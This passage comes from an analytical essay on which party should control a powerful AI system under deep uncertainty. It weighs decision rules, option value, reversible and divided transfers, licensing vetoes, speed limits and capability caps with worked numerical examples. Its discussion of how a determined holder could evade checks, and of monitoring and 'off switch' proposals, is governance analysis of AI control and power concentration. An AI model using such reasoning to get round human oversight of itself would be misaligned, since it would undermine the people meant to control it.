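The firm's weakness is state A, so one could leave the AI with the firm but give outside auditors the power to suspend it. Suppose this raised the firm's score in A from 10 to 45 and lowered its score in each of the other states by 5. The new option's expected score would fall below 50 only if the chance of A was above 83%. With equal probabilities it would average 65, better than any of the original three. The classical rules only rank the options already listed, so adding a new option may matter more than the choice of rule.

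In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. They tested the policies in 1,611 simulated futures that all matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in later emissions. The combination was preferable when there was at least a moderate chance both that climate damage would be severe and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions, for example because technologies became cheaper as more people used them. Planners could act on that result without agreeing on the exact probabilities.

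Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that methods of this kind can repair conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the idea to AI companies and argues that policies that depend on an accurate forecast lead either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence. In experiments about climate change, players who didn't know where the danger point lay stopped contributing to prevention because they couldn't count on one another to act, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome.

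Mengesha therefore proposes a public register of responses. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger each response. They might post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act. A legislature could read the entries before a transfer and find, for example, that the firm and the ministry each expected the other to shut a system down. Mengesha admits that companies would resist, since vague plans leave them free to bargain.

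The method is harder to apply to AI than to carbon taxes. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests building software models that several policy groups could share. But there is no fifty-year record of transformative AI for such a model to match. A model also contains only the possibilities its designers put in, so ten thousand simulated futures based on the advisers' original table would all have left out the state in which neither set of checks holds.

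There is also little evidence that the method leads to better results in the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too recent for anyone to have seen the long-term effects of the policies it has shaped. They conclude that its appeal has to rest on an intuition about good decisions instead of a record of success.

### Good enough under most assumptions

According to that intuition, when probabilities are poorly known, it is better to look for an option that does well enough under a wide range of them than for the best option under one. The economist Herbert Simon called choosing a good enough option "satisficing". His satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one, whereas Lempert's compares all the options and chooses the one that is acceptable under the widest range of probabilities.

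The legislature's decision depends heavily on what counts as good enough. The table gives the share of the 10% to 60% range in which each option reaches a given expected score.

| Score that counts as good enough | Firm | Government | Divided control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 69% | 100% |
| 55 | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| 60 | 34% | 47% | 0% |

A threshold of 50 favours divided control, 55 favours the firm, and 60 favours the government. A legislature would need a reason for its threshold that did not depend on which option it wanted. For example, it might choose the score below which it thought elections would stop working.

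Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper problem, which is that measuring shares of the range treats every part as equally important. That looks like calling every value of p equally likely, which would give the legislature a single probability after all, the average of 35%. At that value the government's expected score is 58.5 and the firm's is 57.25, so the legislature should choose the government.

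They offer the possible reply that the range may just describe a properly vague opinion, not a list of candidates of which one is correct. In that case, a share of the range isn't a probability of anything. They doubt that everyone will accept this, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. The reply also doesn't work when someone counts futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one future will happen.

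They also have a more practical argument for settling for good enough, taken from voting theory. It treats each value of p in the range as a voter. If each votes only for its favourite, the government wins with 52% against the firm's 48%. But if the legislature splits the government option into nearly identical transfers to the defence ministry and the energy ministry, each is the favourite of half the government's voters. Each ministry then gets 26%, and the firm wins. If voters can instead approve every option that reaches the threshold, most who approve of one ministry will also approve of the other, so the split does not hurt the government option.

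This works only if the threshold is a fixed score. Lempert and his colleagues usually measure regret instead, so a new proposal can change which options count as good enough, as the consortium did. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. This seems a good reason to judge the holder of an AI against a fixed standard, but Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method might be better still.

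### Precaution on both sides

In politics, people usually argue for caution by appealing to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad excuse for doing nothing, but doesn't specify what a legislature should do. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

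A strong version of the precautionary principle gives no answer when every choice might end in disaster. It would forbid giving the AI to the government, because the government's checks might fail, and forbid leaving it with the firm for the same reason. Leaving it with the firm scores 10 in state A, even though it may feel like doing nothing because the firm already has the AI. Sunstein has argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers.

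Switching the AI off has its own dangers. People might die of diseases it could have helped cure, and a less careful country might build the next one. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors as a precaution after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The shutdown reduced the risk of another accident, but it also raised electricity prices, and the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more than a thousand people died because they heated their homes less.

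The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took a more modest position before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can predict the outcome and that researchers disagree about scenarios ranging from incredibly good to terrible. He wanted governments to invest in reducing this uncertainty and to make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases. Avoiding all of them is hard because a step that makes one catastrophe less likely, such as taking an AI away from an unchecked firm, can make another more likely.

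Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. But he allows it under some conditions. In two of them, expected value already supports caution, because the worst outcome is fairly likely or is so bad that even a small chance of it matters. He also allows the rule when very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he hesitates if removing the danger would be extremely expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

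In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed a similar limit. He argued that precaution makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities, find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and care little about doing better than the cautious option guarantees. The legislature might meet the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because the difference between a score of 50 and one of 90 could include cures for common diseases, which patients would care about a great deal.

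Gardiner's limit also requires a cautious option that is tolerable in every state of the world. Divided control seemed to be one until the advisers considered that both sets of checks might fail, in which case it scores only 5. No option on the original list is then safe, so the legislature has to ask how likely the firm's checks are to fail compared with the government's.

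## Partial, divided and reversible transfers

Since no option on its list is safe, the legislature could delay the vote, hand over only some of the powers over the AI, or hand them over on terms that let it take them back. Each approach reduces how much it has to predict, because it can respond to what it learns along the way.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices such as whether to log an ancient forest. A forest kept this year can still be logged next year, but logging it can't be undone. Keeping it therefore has an extra value, called option value, which is the value of leaving a choice open until you know more. The economist Claude Henry showed the same year that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too often.

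Suppose the firm already has the AI, and a transfer to the government would be permanent. As before, the firm scores 10 if only the government's checks hold and 80 otherwise, while the government scores 0 if only the firm's checks hold and 90 otherwise. There is a 30% chance that only the firm's checks hold, and a 35% chance of each of the other two states. The expected score is 0.7 × 90 = 63 for transferring the AI now and 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 80 = 55.5 for leaving it with the firm for good.

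If the legislature waited until it knew for certain whether the government's checks would fail, it could transfer the AI only if they would hold. The expected value of this approach would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

No inquiry would be that reliable. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time. In 56% of cases it correctly reports that the government's checks will hold, and the government scores 90. In 6% it wrongly reports that they will hold, and the government scores 0. In 24% it correctly warns that they will fail, so the firm keeps the AI and scores 80. In the remaining 14% the warning is wrong, and the firm keeps the AI and scores 45 on average. The average across all cases is 75.9, so waiting for this inquiry is worth up to 12.9 points.

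On these numbers, an inquiry is useful only if it is right more than about 57% of the time. One that is right 50% or 55% of the time leaves the score at 63, because the government would still be the better bet even after a warning, so the warning wouldn't change the vote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a similar point about slowing AI development, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". While it waits, a legislature could learn something from whether officials obey court orders about AI, but it couldn't learn how a government behaves once it has the system.

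These sums also depend on the firm giving up the AI when asked, which it may refuse to do if its own checks have failed. With the 80% inquiry, waiting stops being worthwhile if an unchecked firm has more than a 58% chance of refusing successfully. If the refusal is certain to succeed, waiting is worth only 53.5.

Transferring the AI with a right to take it back later has the same problem, but worse. The legislature would want it back only if the checks on the government had failed, and then nobody could make the government return it. To be useful, the right has to take effect before the AI's holder can ignore it, or work without the holder's cooperation.

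### Ways of holding something back

| Design | Failure it limits | Main cost | How a determined holder could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authority: more powers after good conduct | Giving everything to a careless holder | Benefits arrive late | Behave well until the last stage |
| Expiry date | A temporary transfer that nobody gets round to ending | The holder has less reason to invest | Pressure the legislature to renew it, or keep a copy |
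| Two-party approval | Abuse by one party acting alone | Deadlock, even in an emergency | Take over the other party, or do a deal with it |
| Outside inspection | Abuse that nobody else knows about | Secrets may leak | Restrict what inspectors see |
| Several holders | Domination by one | More holders who might misuse the AI | Buy, sabotage or outgrow the others |

Granting authority in stages screens out careless abusers better than patient ones. Suppose 30% of possible holders would abuse full control and the rest would pass every stage. If the abusers are careless and have a 50% chance of failing each of three stages, the chance that a holder who passes all three is an abuser falls to about 5%. If they are patient and pass each stage 90% of the time, it falls only to 24%.

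A transfer with an expiry date ends if no one acts to extend it. This matters in the United States because Congress passes few laws. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, only 27 bills became law in 2023. A transfer that takes another law to end could easily last for decades.

Such deadlines have worked. A 1918 law required the American government to return the railways to their owners within 21 months of peace, and Congress did not agree when the treasury secretary, who ran them, asked for five more years. Deadlines have also failed. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, was due to lapse after four years, but a parliament with no opposition left in it renewed the act in 1937 and again in 1939.

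A transfer of AI is also hard to reverse because a government could return the weights and keep a copy. It would be safer to let the government use the model on the firm's computers, because the firm could cut off access when the term ended. But the government would then depend on the firm for the whole term, which an army would probably not accept.

Two-party approval has a military precedent. From 1959 to 1963 Britain had American Thor missiles armed with nuclear warheads, and launching one required a British and an American officer, each with a key. Suppose each party would approve 90% of good uses of an AI and 20% of abuses. If they decide independently, requiring both to approve reduces the share of good uses allowed from 90% to 81%, and the share of abuses from 20% to 4%. If one party has bought the other, or both want the same abuse, most of this protection disappears.

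Inspection can supply the evidence that makes waiting worthwhile, if inspectors see enough. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given them all of it, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that companies couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Inspectors who can only publish their findings also need someone else to act on them.

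### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether Western countries should merge their companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence. A merger would end the race among those companies, but China might race harder in response. A single project might be better protected from spies, but would be a more tempting target. Merging would also remove the competitors that now limit what any one developer can do. Hadshar and Davidson thought the effects on racing and security could go either way, and tentatively opposed a merger because it would concentrate power.

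Whether several holders are safer than one depends on how many of them it takes to do the harm. Suppose each of three holders has an independent 20% chance of escaping its checks. If it takes all three together to dominate a country, because any one of them could resist the others, the chance that they could do so is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single merged project. But if one unchecked holder is enough to do the harm, as it might be with a biological weapon, the chance is 49%. Boaz Barak draws a similar distinction in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He thinks some dangers require tighter control of AI, while preventing concentration of power requires spreading it more widely, and he expects neither extreme to turn out well.

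The 0.8% figure is too optimistic, because three companies under one president, all buying chips from the same factories, wouldn't fail independently. If one official could order all three to cooperate, they would provide little more protection than one company would.

Keeping several projects for now also has option value, because a government can merge companies later but would struggle to split a merged project once the staff had moved to one site and the customers had gone elsewhere. This reason is weaker if delay would be disastrous, as supporters of a national project often believe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a possible American project that seeks a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The institute prefers an "off switch", a monitoring system that would let governments halt dangerous development.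 It argues that the system would lower the risk of war and help prevent authoritarian lock-in if countries built it together.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on what AI companies may do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies or authorised outsiders could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Regulators could also stop a company from training or releasing a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

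This would be a partial transfer through licensing, which gives the government only a veto. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* that Amodei had asked for something similar in June.

The speed limit would stop developers from using their newest model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days. This would give a legislature the most extra time when progress was fastest, which is when it would most need it. If each model took six months to produce the next, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations from 2 a year to about 1.3. If each took two weeks, the same wait would reduce the number from 26 a year to about 3.5, assuming that nobody could do the same work with older models in the meantime.

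Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports an experimental wait of 14 days and a delay of at least six weeks before the company starts training its next model. These steps put the company at some disadvantage, but it can drop them at any time. They also follow a period of rapid acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

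A government can use the power to block AI models to make companies do what it wants, because officials can demand favours in return for approval. A government that wanted to use a company's AI for surveillance might delay the company's next release until it agreed. The Pentagon used supply-chain laws against Anthropic for a similar purpose, and a licensing law would give the government a more direct way to apply pressure. Courts could limit this by requiring published reasons and deciding appeals quickly, so the consequences of even this partial transfer depend on checks on the government.

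The other proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even if it is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the system.

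Such a limit would reduce every holder's power instead of moving power from one holder to another. The earlier formula gave a spread of outcomes of 6.3 for an unchecked leader with a very powerful AI. If a limit halved what the AI could do for good or harm, the spread would drop to 3.6. Choosing the wrong holder would then do less harm to the legislature's interests.

However, a firm or a dictator could still run millions of copies of an AI limited to being only slightly smarter than a person, which might be enough to replace most officials and soldiers. The proposal addresses the risk that people won't understand AI systems, but does much less about the risk that nobody will be able to stop whoever holds them.

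The proposal is also far from being a rule, because Altman and Brockman don't say where the limits should be or who would enforce them. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. But a company can train a model to be much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting text, so measuring capability would depend largely on the other tests OpenAI would use alongside perplexity.

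Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If the ban worked, there would be no superintelligent system to transfer. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

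### Preparing the government to step in

A government can't use a veto well if its officials don't understand the models. To address this, Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the expertise, information channels and legal powers to regulate competently if they have to. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

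They want companies to report on their most advanced models, and the law to protect employees who warn officials of a danger. They also want the government to test models itself, recruit better technical staff and help companies protect their model weights. They say one proposed American reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They think the stakes are so high that almost any such expense is justified, even if there is a 95% chance of wasting it.

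Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. A Californian bill in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature, though voters have less control over an agency.

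In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Dean Ball similarly favours "no regrets" measures, which would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives, because regulation tends to lock in its drafters' assumptions. He opposed the Californian bill but named a new capability that would change his mind, and he supported a successor bill after OpenAI released a model with that capability. One of his readers objected that caution can also lock in a harmful path if governments do nothing while they can still act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect much slower change, also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

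The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the capacity it had built. Waiting was worth 87 with perfect information because the AI stayed with the firm whenever the government's checks failed. But if an unchecked government had a 50% chance of seizing the AI, waiting would be worth only 75. If it were certain to seize the AI, waiting would be worth 63, no more than handing the AI over at once.

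Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk, and suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that many kinds of capacity, such as skill in testing models for safety, do little to help a government threaten its citizens. This seems right for reporting rules and whistleblower protection, but less convincing for staff and secure facilities. They themselves say that a sudden government AI project would go better if the government had qualified people ready, and the same people would be useful to a president who ignored the courts.

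Who controls the agency therefore matters as much as how skilled it is. A reader replying to a shorter version of Bullock's (2026) argument cited a Supreme Court ruling from a week earlier that, the reader said, let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If so, whoever won the next presidential election could use the expertise built up there.

The other objection is that rivals may not wait while a government prepares. If each month of delay subtracted 2 points, the 80% inquiry would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about six and a half months. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company could lose its lead during a delay of that length.

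But putting off a transfer doesn't require anyone to stop building. The firm can keep improving its AI while the legislature investigates, and most of what Winter and Bullock propose would cost taxpayers money without slowing developers much. The objection is stronger against Amodei's speed limits, especially if China didn't adopt them. However, if the firm carries on and its AI improves quickly, the firm may be harder to overrule by the time the legislature is ready to vote.
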